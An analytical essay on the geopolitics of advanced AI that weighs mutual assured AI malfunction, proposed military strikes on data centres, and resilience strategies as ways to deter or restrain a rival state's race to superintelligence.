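Partial reassurance may still be enough to prevent war. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 50 per cent chance that AI can bring total dominance, a 50 per cent chance that the United States will achieve it first, and a 50 per cent chance that it would then try to destroy their government. The combined risk they see is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. If American measures halve the last of the three probabilities, the combined risk falls to about 6 per cent, which might be too low to justify a war.

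This kind of restraint is compatible with an American lead. An agreement to limit AI, however, would require both sides to stop, so assurance under it would depend mostly on verification.

### The reply to the critics

In September 2025 Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered these objections in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

Critics doubted that governments would have the foresight to act in time, or that one country could gain a decisive lead when the United States and China were only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence and cyber agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare to disrupt it, and that automated research could turn a lead of months into an enormous one. The first point is persuasive about preparation, but political leaders would have to approve an attack, and they may judge the danger differently from their agencies.

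The RAND researchers object that threatening sabotage is coercive. Proponents answer that sabotage is self-defence against an aggressive bid for total dominance. They expect international norms to change as governments come to understand the danger, but existing law does not treat a training run as an armed attack.

Proponents of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) argue that it does not create the risk of war, because poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous. They are largely right, but a public policy of sabotage could add to the danger by giving each side a reason to hide its projects and to suspect sabotage behind every technical failure.

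One objection to MAIM is that it differs from nuclear deterrence. Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that make nuclear deterrence work, including clear attribution and weapons that survive a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because it relies on disrupting a project in advance rather than on retaliation. This answers part of the list, but it also means that MAIM lacks the main source of nuclear stability. Missiles that can survive a first strike let a country wait, whereas under MAIM a country that waits too long may lose everything.

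They compare disruption in advance to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison has since become discouraging, because inspectors lost access to the sites after the strikes of June 2025.

Some argue that a threat can be useful even if the rival continues, because repeated, limited interventions would still slow the project and push its developers towards less dangerous methods. The rival would also have to spend money on protection, and if it refused every demand for transparency, other states would learn something about its intentions. This is a good answer to the claim that sabotage must stop a project to be useful, but it applies to managing a race, not enforcing a ban.

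One objection to such threats is that their red lines are too vague. Proponents reply that fully automated AI research is a usable line, since most projections have it taking months or years to produce superintelligence. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need precise lines, noting that nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though nobody knows exactly what response would follow. But a grid failure is obvious to everyone, while AI research can become automated gradually inside a private company, which weakens the comparison.

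The last argument for such threats is that states will not accept intrusive inspections without a strong reason, which mutual vulnerability could provide. Inspections would make the threats safer and more accurate, but the threats have to come first, when both sides know least about each other.

### Planning for strikes

The question reached mainstream American policy debate in August 2026 with *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a CNAS report by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The report recommends a planning exercise for officials to work out when and how to block a Chinese project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide variety of tasks. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first.

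Stokes wanted the government to consider military strikes on data centres, among other options, and to work out what intelligence it would need to justify a strike. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, called striking data centres over their possible future use "the height of recklessness", because it could start a war between two nuclear powers.

Holding an exercise does not mean planning an attack, and it might teach officials how little a strike would achieve. But the goal of such a strike would not be to enforce a shared limit. If the United States bombed Chinese laboratories while its own kept working, it would offer China nothing in return for restraint. The report itself weakens the case for taking this risk, finding that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance and that China may never make AGI its main aim.

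*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, RAND, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that a rival's breakthrough would be less frightening and less useful. This is an alternative to trying to win the AI race or restrict it. Mueller was also one of MAIM's critics at RAND, and the two strategies conflict directly because MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable.

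Countries that prepared to withstand the transition to advanced AI would be less tempted to strike first, though how well this works depends on whether their defences can keep up. James Fearon, in the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that would be hard to overcome even with superintelligence. If so, a country that fell behind in AI could still deter an attack. But resilience against a rival's weapons offers little protection from an AI system that nobody controls, and it would not enforce any limit on building one.

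### A company, a weaker state and a nuclear rival

What a threat of force can add to an agreement depends on the target.

| Target | What force could do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| A company in a state that keeps the agreement | Police can shut the site and seize the chips | The government's willingness to act against its own industry |
| A weaker state | Strikes could destroy most of its chips, and an embargo could stop it replacing them | Hidden sites, copied weights and retaliation against neighbours |
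| A nuclear-armed rival | Sabotage might delay a project by months | Many sites, a domestic chip industry and the risk of nuclear war |

A government does not need military force to restrain a company based in its own country. A foreign government that sabotaged the company would be attacking another state's territory and could turn a commercial dispute into a confrontation between states.

Strikes could plausibly enforce a low cap only against a weaker state. If a coalition destroyed 900 of a state's 1,000 H100s, the remaining 100 would need more than nine months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, and an embargo could keep the state from buying replacements. But the coalition would first have to find the chips, and the state could send its model weights abroad or publish them before the strikes. A state without nuclear weapons can also retaliate against nearby data centres, as Iran's attacks in the Gulf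 show.

A nuclear-armed rival could respond to the same strike by destroying the attacker's cities. It would also have more chips left and more ways to replace them, so the attacker would take a much greater risk for a smaller effect. Covert sabotage is less likely to start a war, but a saboteur who stays hidden can't easily tell the victim what to stop doing, and one who comes forward to make the demand invites retaliation. Sabotage can realistically delay the rival by some months at most, which is useful only if the two governments negotiate during that time.
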